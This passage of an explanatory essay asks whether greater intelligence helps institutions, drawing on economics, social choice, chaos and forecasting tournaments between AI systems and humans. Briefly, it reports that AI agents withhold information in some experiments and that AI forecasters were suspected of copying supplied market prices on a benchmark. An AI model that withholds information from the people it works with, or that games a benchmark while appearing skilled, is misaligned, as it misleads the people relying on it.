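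These experiments show how badly groups do when a hidden profile exists, but they don't show how common hidden profiles are, because the researchers arranged the facts to mislead each member. In a real committee, the facts may often all point the same way.

In the simplified example, each member already draws the right conclusion from what she knows, so better reasoning about the candidates would not help. She needs to realise that the others may know something different, and ask them. A clever member might well think of this, but a chair could get the same result by having everyone list what they know before anyone names a favourite.

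### Sending up only the hard problems

An institution can send each problem to someone who knows how to solve it, without bringing all its knowledge together. The economist Luis Garicano developed this idea in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who therefore spend no time on easy ones.

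Suppose each reviewer at the vaccine agency meets one problem an hour, solves 80 per cent of them, and takes the rest to a senior statistician, who spends 12 minutes on each. Each reviewer then uses an average of 2.4 minutes of the statistician's time per hour, so one statistician can serve 25 reviewers. If the reviewers learn to solve 90 per cent of their problems, the statistician can serve 50. The statistician can also serve 50 if the reviewers still solve 80 per cent but explain their questions clearly enough that each takes only six minutes.

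When reviewers halve the share of problems they can't solve, one statistician can serve twice as many reviewers. Greater expertise is also especially valuable at the top of the hierarchy, because 25 or 50 people draw on it. But this works only if reviewers recognise which problems are too hard for them. If a reviewer wrongly believes she has solved a problem, the statistician never hears about it, so her expertise can't help.

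### A model of competence and coordination

Imas and colleagues combine the benefits of working together and the costs of coordination in one formula. The output per worker of a firm with *m* workers is

*F*/*m* = *L* × e<sup>φ*m*/(1 + *m*)</sup> × (1 + *m*)<sup>*y*</sup> × 1/(1 + *m*).

*L* is the firm's competence, the harmonic mean of its average skills in coding and writing. The next factor represents the gain from dividing the work, which grows quickly while the firm is small and then levels off. The size of this gain, φ, is set at 7/4. The last two factors represent workers building on their colleagues' work and splitting their attention among more people. The members' average coordination, *y*, determines which effect is stronger.

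To find the best size, take the logarithm of the formula. Its slope with respect to *m* is φ/(1 + *m*)<sup>2</sup> − (1 − *y*)/(1 + *m*), which is zero when

*m* = φ/(1 − *y*) − 1.

Greater competence multiplies output by the same factor at every group size, so it raises the whole curve without changing the size at which output peaks.

Imas and colleagues illustrate the model with six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and writers have the reverse. Coders and writers both have a coordination of 0.75, which gives a best size of 1.75/0.25 − 1, or six workers. Coordinators have a skill of only 1 in each task but a coordination of 0.97.

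Six coders produce 29.8 units in total when they work together, compared with 21.8 when they work alone, but their competence as a group is still that of a single coder, 1.8. A firm of three coders and three writers averages 5 in both coding and writing, so its competence is 5. Without any improvement in individual skills, each member of the mixed firm produces 13.8 units, compared with 5.0 per member in the group of six coders.

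Two such firms together produce 165.3 units. If they merged into a firm of twelve, they would produce 158.9, only 4 per cent less. A firm can therefore be twice the best size without losing much output.

Adding a coordinator to each firm raises the firms' combined output to 182.0, a gain of 8.3 units per coordinator. A coordinator working alone would produce only about 2.3 units, so a test of individual skills would badly underestimate her contribution. At this firm size, though, one more coordinator would add about 8.0 units at the margin, compared with about 13.8 for one more coder or writer. Coordination becomes more valuable as firms grow.

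The table shows the best size and output per worker for firms with a competence of 5, and for firms whose members are twice as good at both tasks.

| Average coordination | Best size | Output per worker, competence 5 | Output per worker, competence 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| 0.85 | 11 | 17.1 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 22.9 | 45.8 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 | 54.1 |
| 1 | none | approaches 28.8 | approaches 57.5 |
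| Above 1 | none | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Doubling everyone's skills doubles output per worker but leaves the group's best size unchanged. Better coordination raises both output per worker and the best size. Below the threshold of 1, though, its effect on output per worker is modest. Improving coordination from 0.75 to 1 raises output per worker only slightly more than doubling everyone's skills does.

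Imas and colleagues get a similar contrast when they add AI agents. They start with AI that matches the average person working alone, with a competence of 1.69 and a coordination of 0.78. A firm of seven such agents produces 4.9 units per agent, compared with 13.0 per person in the human teams, which combine people with different strengths. Raising the AI's competence to 12 increases output to 35.2 per agent, but the best firm size remains about seven. Raising its coordination to 0.99 instead increases the best firm size to 174, but output per agent reaches only 9.1.

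When coordination is exactly 1, output per worker always rises with firm size but never passes a ceiling. Above 1, there is no ceiling. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold "supercooperative" and find that, in a large enough market, a single giant AI firm would supply almost everything.

However, crossing the threshold does not necessarily bring large gains. With a coordination of 1.01, a firm that is already large must grow tenfold to raise output per worker by 2.3 per cent. With a coordination of 1.6, a value they use in one example, the same growth would roughly quadruple output per worker. They also expect that regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity would prevent a single firm from taking over. It is unclear whether AI will cross the threshold, and the estimates they cite for current agents are well below it.

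### Improving one skill or all of them

In the model, more intelligence brings diminishing returns only when some skills improve and others don't, as with the coder working alone. If every skill rises by the same proportion, so do competence and output, however high the skills already are.

The next table follows the firm of three coders and three writers, with coordination fixed at 0.75.

| Average coding skill | Average writing skill | Competence | Output per worker |
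|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 6.7 | 18.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 8 | 22.0 |
| 40 | 5 | 8.9 | 24.5 |
| Unlimited | 5 | approaches 10 | approaches 27.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 27.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 55.1 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 110.2 |

The first doubling of coding skill adds 4.6 units per worker, the second adds 3.7 and the third adds 2.4. Even unlimited coding skill would raise output no more than doubling both coding and writing skill once. The writers' skill is limiting the firm, but if it looked only at its coders, it might conclude that it had nearly reached a threshold.

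The ceiling in this table comes from using a harmonic mean. The general version of the model also allows a geometric mean, the square root of coding skill times writing skill. With a geometric mean, the same three doublings would raise competence from 5 to 7.1, 10 and 14.1, and further doublings would keep raising it without limit. We therefore cannot tell from the model whether one weak skill really imposes a ceiling, because that depends on how well one skill can replace another in a particular kind of work.

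The proportional gains from improving every skill also follow from the formula's definition of skill, in which a 10 is twice as productive as a 5. Benchmark scores aren't measured in units of productivity, so the formula cannot predict how much the next improvement in them will raise productivity. The formula also describes only output, which can be high even when a firm has decided to make the wrong thing.

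### An assumed formula

Imas and colleagues call their formula "a little 'ad hoc'" and present their results as scenarios, not forecasts. They chose its shape and most of its numbers to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data on firms. Taken literally, the formula implies that a firm with 100,000 employees can be at its best size only if their average coordination is about 0.99998. Real firms reach such sizes partly because they divide people into teams and set standards, as Boeing does, but the formula doesn't represent these arrangements separately.

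The formula's best group size does not depend on members' competence, whereas in Garicano's model more able reviewers ask fewer questions, so one statistician can serve more of them and the best size rises. The formula's result therefore depends on an assumption about how organisations work, which is probably wrong wherever able people need less supervision.

Perhaps the most serious limitation is that a single number stands for every obstacle to working together. Imas and colleagues count the effort of communicating, a poor grasp of shared norms and conflicts of interest all as weak coordination. Two firms could both have a coordination of 0.75 for different reasons. If one keeps garbling its orders, cleverer managers would probably help. If two department heads in the other are competing for the same promotion, cleverer managers might not help, because the two may already understand each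 other perfectly.

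## Can more intelligence settle conflicts of interest?

Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, started out as a planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), he recalls that the company had built a computer model with thousands of variables to advise top managers on where to invest. When he visited the factories to collect data, people there wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. After some months he advised the company to give up the project.

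Some of the data would have been poor even if everyone had been honest. But a more powerful model would not have given factory managers a reason to be honest, and cleverer managers would have produced more convincing false numbers. Cleverer head office staff might have caught more of the false numbers, so it is hard to say whether the company would have invested better if everyone had become more intelligent at once. In some experiments, AI agents withhold information too.

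### Ignorance or interests?

In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoğlu and Robinson make a similar argument about whole countries. They reject the "ignorance hypothesis", the idea that poor countries are poor because their rulers don't know which policies would make them rich.

Acemoğlu and Robinson give the example of a shoe factory planned in Ghana under Kwame Nkrumah, its first leader after independence. Trucks would have carried hides more than 500 miles from the north to a tannery in the south, then taken the leather about 200 miles north to the factory and the shoes another 200 miles south to the customers. Nkrumah had good advice, including from the economist and future Nobel laureate Arthur Lewis, but they say he chose such projects because he needed to buy political support. The factory was a terrible decision for the stated goal of developing Ghana, but it may have been sensible for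 a leader trying to stay in power.

Kofi Busia, who came to power in Ghana in 1969, also kept food cheap for city dwellers at farmers' expense. In December 1971, during an economic crisis, he agreed with the International Monetary Fund to devalue the currency sharply. Riots followed, the army overthrew him, and the new government reversed the devaluation. Acemoğlu and Robinson conclude that rulers who make their countries poor "get it wrong not by mistake or ignorance but on purpose".

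The examples are persuasive, but authors looking for such cases would find them even if they were atypical. A 2012 review in The American Interest, *Acemoglu and Robinson on Why Nations Fail*, notes that the book leaves out the statistics and game theory of their academic work. In *Why Nations Fail: A Contrarian Take*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes Nathan Smith, who calls the book "fatally unrigorous" and says that it persuades by "selective anecdotes".

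Acemoğlu and Robinson also argue that if ignorance were the problem, well-meaning leaders would quickly learn which policies work. This seems too optimistic, because a government sees the results of the policy it chose but not those of the alternatives. Ignorance even plays a part in their story about Busia, since they say that the international institutions pressing him to devalue had no idea how big a political gamble he was taking. Better-informed advisers might have suggested a slower devaluation, or one that compensated the cities.

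Voters can be mistaken as well. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Caplan argues that democracies often adopt harmful economic policies because voters sincerely believe in them. If he is right, better reasoning by voters would improve those policies even if voters' interests stayed the same.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

If a policy harms people more than it benefits the ruler, they should be able to pay the ruler to change it and still come out ahead. The economist Ronald Coase applied this reasoning to private disputes, arguing that people should reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the legal rights, as long as bargaining costs nothing and courts enforce agreements. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Acemoglu argued that the same reasoning fails in politics mainly because nobody can enforce a promise against the person who holds power.

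Suppose a ruler takes 40 of the 100 units that his country produces each year. Independent courts would encourage investment and raise production to 150, but he would lose most of his power and receive only 10.

| | Ruler | Citizens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Reform | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Reform, and citizens pay the ruler 50 | 60 | 90 | 150 |

Everyone prefers the last row to the first. But if the citizens promise to pay after the reform, they have little reason to keep their promise, because the ruler will have given up the power to make them pay. If they pay first, he can take the money and cancel the reform. He could instead stay in power and promise to tax less, but once people had built factories, he would gain by taxing them heavily. They expect this, so they don't build. The bargain fails even though everyone knows about it and reasons correctly, and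 more intelligent people would only foresee the failure sooner.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, by Sebastian Galiani and colleagues, tested this idea in the laboratory. Groups reached better outcomes when the rules gave players more ways to commit themselves, even if only some players could do so. The experiment supports Acemoglu's explanation, but its players could rely on the researchers to enforce commitments, and citizens facing a dictator have no such enforcer.

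Firms are usually in a better position than rulers because they don't control the courts they operate under. The chief executive discussed earlier, who kept to a failing strategy to save his job, might agree to leave in return for a large payment. The board can put the payment in a contract before he admits that the strategy has failed, and he can sue if the firm doesn't pay.

### A team that shares its output

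Conflicts of interest can also arise among people who all want their team to do well. Suppose ten gardeners share the income of a market garden equally, and nobody can see how hard anyone else works. Each extra hour a gardener works in a month produces vegetables worth £20. The first extra hour costs her about £1 in lost free time, the second about £2, and so on, so *e* extra hours cost her about *e*<sup>2</sup>/2 pounds.

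If a gardener kept everything she produced, she would work 20 extra hours. But she receives only a tenth of it, or £2 an hour, so she works only two. Each gardener then earns an extra £40 and gives up free time worth £2, for a net gain of £38. If all ten worked 20 extra hours, each would earn an extra £400 and give up free time worth £200, for a net gain of £200.

Now suppose the gardeners become clever enough to produce twice as much per hour. Each works four extra hours and gains £152, four times as much as before. If everyone worked 40 extra hours, which is now the best number, each would gain £800. Greater ability makes the gardeners much better off, but because they work too little, they still achieve only 19 per cent of the possible gain, the same share as before.

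Unequal shares would not solve the problem. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström proved that when only a team's total output is visible, no way of dividing all of it can lead every member to work the ideal amount. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, explains the proof roughly like this. At the ideal level of effort, a gardener who works slightly less, so that output falls by £1, saves about £1 worth of effort. To deter her, the rule must cut her pay by at least £1. But nobody knows who slacked, so the rule must cut the pay of all ten gardeners by at least £1 each, or £10 in total. Their total pay can fall by only £1, because they share exactly what they produce.

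The team can avoid this problem by letting someone else keep part of the output. In the original garden, ideal effort produces an extra £4,000. An owner could pay each gardener £300 if output reaches £4,000 and nothing otherwise, and keep the remaining £1,000. If the others do their part, a gardener who slacks saves at most £200 worth of effort and loses £300. This works without making anyone more intelligent. But if output is £1 short, the owner keeps £3,999, so she has a strong interest in the team narrowly missing the target. Bad weather could also cost honest gardeners all their pay.

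*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) describes repeated dealings as another simple solution, but points out that hidden information makes the problem harder. In a long cycling race, each rider knows much better than the team's managers how fit he is that day. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his managers had riders help an unwell team leader on a day when Cavendish was strong.

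Intelligence can help where it reveals who did what, since Holmström assumes in his proof that nobody can tell. He explains in his lecture that any signal is useful for setting pay if it adds information about what a worker did, even if it is very noisy. A clever supervisor, or software that analyses work records, might extract much more information from such signals.

But clever workers can learn to satisfy the measure without doing the work. Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where large bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. After 25 years of research on incentives, he thinks firms should usually avoid strong financial incentives, and sometimes should not link pay to performance at all.

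### Committees that want different things

Condorcet's proof that large juries are usually right assumes that one option is correct. He also discovered what can happen when voters want different things. Suppose three members of a vaccine committee rank their options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Approve for everyone | Approve for the elderly | Wait for more data |
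| Member 2 | Approve for the elderly | Wait for more data | Approve for everyone |
| Member 3 | Wait for more data | Approve for everyone | Approve for the elderly |

Members 1 and 3 prefer approval for everyone to approval for the elderly. Members 1 and 2 prefer approval for the elderly to waiting, and members 2 and 3 prefer waiting to approval for everyone. Whatever the committee chooses, two of its three members would rather have something else.

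The order of votes then decides the result. If the committee first votes between the two kinds of approval and then compares the winner with waiting, it will wait. If it first compares waiting with approval for the elderly, it will approve the vaccine for everyone. A clever chair who knows the members' preferences can get any of the three results by choosing the order, unless the members work out her plan and vote strategically.

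Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that other rules besides majority voting have such problems. He considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He added two conditions that seem mild: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too, and the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how members rank those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which the group always prefers what one particular member prefers, meets all these conditions.

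Arrow's theorem doesn't depend on how intelligent the voters are. But committees may still be able to make sensible decisions, because the theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible combination of preferences, and many combinations cause no trouble. If three voters each rank three options at random, only one combination in 18 produces a cycle. Arrow's conditions also exclude information about how strongly people prefer one option to another, which real committees often consider.

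Discussion can make cycles less likely. Suppose member 3 had put approval for the elderly last because she thought it would stop the trial, and a colleague convinces her that the trial can continue. She moves approval for the elderly up to second, and it now beats both alternatives by two votes to one. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) reports evidence of this kind of change in organised public discussions. Afterwards, more participants ranked the options as if they lay along a single line, particularly on issues that had received little attention before. When everyone ranks the options this way, majority voting cannot produce a cycle.

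A rule can also serve one goal and harm another even if nobody is pursuing a private interest. Van de Poll (2026), in *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations*, describes a rule that improves one measure of performance by two units and worsens two others by one unit each, so applying it more vigorously produces no net gain. The paper is theoretical, and its sum treats a unit of every goal as equally valuable, but people often disagree about how much each goal is worth.

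### Ability in the service of a side

People may also use their intelligence to defend what their side already believes. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* by asking Americans to interpret the results of an invented experiment. In one version, a rash improved in 223 patients who used a skin cream and worsened in 75. Among patients who didn't use it, the rash improved in 107 and worsened in 21. The cream's users did worse, since 75 per cent of them improved compared with 84 per cent of the others, but the cream can seem to work because 223 is the largest of the four numbers.

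People who were good with numbers interpreted the figures correctly more often. The researchers then presented the same figures as data on whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. This time, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics, so the most numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed most. The researchers suggested that numerate people check the figures carefully when they dislike the obvious answer and otherwise accept it.

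The result became famous, but it has not held up well. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) found little sign that numerate people were more biased. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reached the same conclusion. Even the original pattern was not necessarily evidence of bias, because someone with good reasons to think that a policy works should double-check a table that seems to show otherwise. Intelligent people can argue for a side, but there is no good evidence that intelligence generally makes them more partisan.

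Intelligent people can also stop asking questions because their institution rewards them for staying quiet. Alvesson and Spicer (2012) call this functional stupidity in *A Stupidity-Based Theory of Organizations*. They describe organisations whose educated staff use their intelligence within narrow limits and avoid asking why they are doing something or whether it makes sense. Managers discourage doubt, and employees learn to silence their own. This makes work run smoothly and protects careers, but it lets serious mistakes go unnoticed.

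The account will sound familiar to many office workers, but it is a theory with little measurement behind it. It is also hard to test, since people in a quiet meeting may be afraid to object or may agree. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 34 said they had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. This shows that people keep quiet, but not how much their silence harms decisions or whether more intelligent employees keep quiet more often.

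### Do smarter people cooperate more?

There is better evidence that intelligence can reduce conflict. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) reports an experiment at the University of Warwick in which students took an intelligence test and, two days later, played games with others who had similar scores. The students did not know how the researchers had grouped them.

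One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each received 48 points. If one betrayed the other, the betrayer received 50 and the victim 12. If both betrayed, each received 25. After each round, the same pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing again, so a pair played four rounds on average before everyone got a new partner.

High and low scorers cooperated at similar rates at first. The high scorers' rate then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent, while the low scorers' rate stayed at about 40 per cent. Low scorers more often betrayed a partner right after both had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but lost them more in later rounds. High scorers punished betrayal at least as reliably as low scorers did, and perhaps more so.

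Intelligence made little difference in games where betrayal brought no immediate gain. Except in one unusual session, high and low scorers both rarely cooperated when the chance of another round fell to 50 per cent, so the high scorers were not simply nicer.

The more rounds players expect, the less sure they need to be of a partner before cooperation is worth trying. Suppose one player cooperates until her partner betrays her, and another always betrays. With four rounds expected, the first scores 4 × 48 = 192 points against a cooperative partner and the second scores 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. Against a partner who always betrays, the first loses 13 points by trying to cooperate. Cooperation is therefore worth trying if there is at least about a 16 per cent chance that the partner is cooperative. With two rounds expected, the gain shrinks from 67 points to 21 while the possible loss stays at 13,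 so the chance must be at least about 38 per cent. Cooperation would still have scored better in the shorter game if enough players had expected it, but intelligence alone usually didn't create that expectation.

Proto and colleagues also ran sessions that mixed high and low scorers. Their results did not differ significantly from those of sessions with only high scorers, perhaps because the better players taught the others that betrayal would leave them worse off. A group might therefore need only some intelligent members to cooperate well. But the immediate gain from betrayal in this game was only 2 points on top of 48, a much smaller temptation than that facing a minister who could enrich himself by breaking a promise.

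Knowing how intelligent other people are can undo some of the benefit of intelligence. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players each other's intelligence scores. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell, as more intelligent players put less trust in partners with lower scores. In a game where players needed to coordinate but preferred slightly different outcomes, the more intelligent ones tried to force their own preferred outcome.

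The economist Garett Jones extends the argument to nations in *Hive Mind* (2016). Across countries, one more point of average IQ is associated with roughly 6 per cent higher income per person, while within a country, one more point for an individual is associated with only about 1 per cent higher wages. Jones thinks the association is stronger between countries partly because people with higher scores are more patient, vote for better policies and cooperate more. In an earlier review of prisoner's dilemma experiments at American universities, he found that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for each additional 100 points in the university's average score on the SAT, a common admissions test.

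The evidence for his claim about nations is much weaker than the experimental evidence. Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas (2010) found that widely used estimates of average scores in sub-Saharan Africa left out many studies with higher results. Richer countries also have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores, so some of the effect must run from income to intelligence. Differences in intelligence also would not explain why South Korea became so much richer than North Korea after 1945, since the two had shared a language, a culture and a long history. Acemoğlu and Robinson's emphasis on institutions fits this case far better.

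### Which conflicts better reasoning can ease

Better reasoning helps most when people will deal with each other again, as in the Warwick experiment, or when there is a bargain nobody has thought of yet. The economist Dani Rodrik describes such a bargain in *When Ideas Trump Interests* (2014). When China began to introduce markets, farmers still had to deliver a fixed quota of grain to the state at a low price, but could sell anything beyond it at market prices. City dwellers kept their cheap food, and farmers had a reason to grow more. Freeing all prices at once would have turned city dwellers against the government, as Busia's devaluation did in Ghana.

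Acemoğlu and Robinson instead argue that China's reforms happened because Deng Xiaoping and his allies defeated their opponents in the Communist Party, and that better economic advice had little to do with it. The two explanations are compatible. Deng had to win before he could reform anything, but a reform with few losers must have been easier to carry out and keep. Intelligence can help people find a bargain, though their interests determine which ones they will accept.

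Better reasoning does little to settle conflicts between two department heads who want the same promotion, or between vaccine committee members who agree on the facts but not on how to weigh delay against side effects. It may help the committee members see exactly where they disagree, and perhaps change someone's mind.

More intelligence can settle some conflicts that arise because promises can't be enforced. Clever people can design ways to make promises binding, such as leaving money with a third party who releases it once both sides have done their part. But the third party must be outside both sides' control, which is difficult to arrange when one side is the government. A ruler who plans to hand over power may accept foreign guarantees or money in a foreign bank, but one who wants to keep power has no reason to accept any arrangement that would bind him, however well designed.

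## How far can better thinking see into an unpredictable future?

People who agree on what they want and trust one another still have to make decisions before they know how events will turn out. Better reasoning makes many forecasts more accurate, which improves the decisions that depend on them. But if some events are unpredictable for any reasoner, more intelligence can improve forecasts only up to a limit.

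### Errors that grow

Mathematicians call a system chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The weather is the best-known example. If a measurement is wrong by δ<sub>0</sub> and errors grow at a rate λ, the forecast is wrong by δ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λ*t*</sup> after a time *t*. The forecast stops being useful when this error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the horizon,

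*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ<sub>0</sub>).

Measuring ten times as precisely divides δ<sub>0</sub> by ten, which adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon, however precise the original measurement was.

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half, so that λ is about 0.46 per day.

| Measurement error, as a share of the tolerance | Horizon | Gain from last step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 days | – |
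| 0.1% | 15 days | 5 days |
| 0.01% | 20 days | 5 days |
| 0.001% | 25 days | 5 days |

In the table, making the measurements a thousand times as precise extends the forecast horizon only from 10 days to 25. The first two rows are realistic. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues put the current horizon at about 10 days and estimated that a tenfold gain in precision would add up to five. The later rows overstate the horizon, because errors on the smallest scales, such as single clouds, grow fastest. Each further gain in precision therefore adds less time than the one before, and forecasts of daily weather probably cannot reach much beyond two weeks.

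AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* applies the same reasoning to pinball. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's round disks, so an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could foresee three or four bounces. If she could place it a million times as precisely, she could foresee fewer than nine additional bounces.

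AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that nobody can know some important things about the future, "even with arbitrarily high intelligence", because quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurement and chaos magnifies whatever error remains. The argument is sound for a reasoner who only observes events and doesn't influence them. But we can't tell from it how close today's institutions are to the limit, or how many of their decisions it affects.

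A power company that wants to station repair crews for a storm three weeks away faces this limit. A government trying to predict the week in which a riot will start may face a similar limit, since a single rumour can set one off, although nobody has measured a growth rate for riots. But the power company can estimate how many storms to expect over ten years, because many chaotic systems have stable averages. An education ministry knows roughly how many 15-year-olds it will have to teach in ten years, because those children have already been born. Errors may also grow only in proportion to time. For example, a watch that is ten times as accurate takes ten times as long to be a minute wrong.

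### Predicting people's lives

Most institutions care more about people than about storms, and people's lives may be hard to predict for other reasons. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well researchers could predict them. The researchers received survey data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables covering the years from a child's birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers scored the entries on families whose outcomes they had kept secret.

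The 160 teams that submitted predictions, many of them using machine learning, were scored by *R*<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every family. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.2 reduces the typical error by 11 per cent (1 − √0.8), and 0.05 reduces it by less than 3 per cent. A simple regression on four variables did nearly as well.

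The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and the size of an error depended more on the family than on the method. This suggests that the teams lacked information rather than cleverness. But the data had three times as many variables as families, so even an excellent method would have struggled to learn complicated patterns.

Later work supports both explanations. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They attributed the errors partly to things the surveys had missed or that happened after the last survey, and partly to having too little data to learn from. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues used far more data in *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (2024). They trained a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots,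 on Danish national registers covering about six million people. It predicted who would die within four years roughly a tenth better than the next-best method. The gain was real but moderate, and early death may be easier or harder to predict than school grades. The 2020 result therefore doesn't establish a limit on what better methods could predict with better data.

### The best human forecasters

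Forecasting tournaments test judgement about single events, such as whether a government will fall by a given date. From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a large one, which the Good Judgment Project won. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, among others, led the project, which improved its forecasts in three ways.

*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that about an hour's training in probability and common biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent. Teams were 23 per cent more accurate than individuals, according to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015). The project also picked out the top 2 per cent of its forecasters each year, called them superforecasters and had them work together. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that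 Mellers and colleagues found superforecasters as reliable 300 days ahead as regular forecasters were 60 days ahead. This advantage came from both selection and working in a strong team. Still, it shows that regular forecasters were well short of the best accuracy possible.

Accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. Tetlock and Gardner say that in Tetlock's earlier research, experts' predictions approached chance at about five years. But the decline depends on the subject. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

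The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, using 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. Perhaps both groups had learned nearly everything that could be known, or perhaps forecasting skill and expert knowledge improved accuracy by about the same amount.

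### AI forecasters catch up

Testing AI on past events is risky because a model may have read about what happened. *ForecastBench* (2024) avoided this problem by using only questions whose answers nobody yet knew. At first, the models clearly trailed superforecasters.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast for an event that happens scores 0.3<sup>2</sup>, or 0.09, and a 50 per cent forecast always scores 0.25. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a survey by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that in October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench and the model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101.

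In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for evidence and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

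Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024, and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone with little chance to update their forecasts. Both points are fair, though the company has a stake in the answer because it sells human forecasts. The institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

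Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. ForecastBench gives every entrant, human or machine, the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, calculated what an entrant would score by submitting that price as its forecast. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better. The superforecasters and Cassi's system beat that score by only about 5 and 6 points, respectively, on a 100-point scale.

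Metaculus has run more recent comparisons between a team of ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", and a team of the ten best bots. In the table, a negative score means the Pros won.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
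| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The Pros' lead in that row could easily be chance (*p* = 0.935), but four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. In spring, nine of the ten did.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines, and AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, working alone, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the questions covered no more than the next four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. Metaculus's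 comparisons of AI systems with Pros are better evidence, and they also suggest that the two are roughly equal over a few months.

### Was it a large gain?

In a tournament, a tiny improvement can move a forecaster from tenth place to first. On ForecastBench, the 0.02 gap in Brier score was small compared with GPT-4.5's existing lead of 0.149 over a constant answer of 50 per cent.

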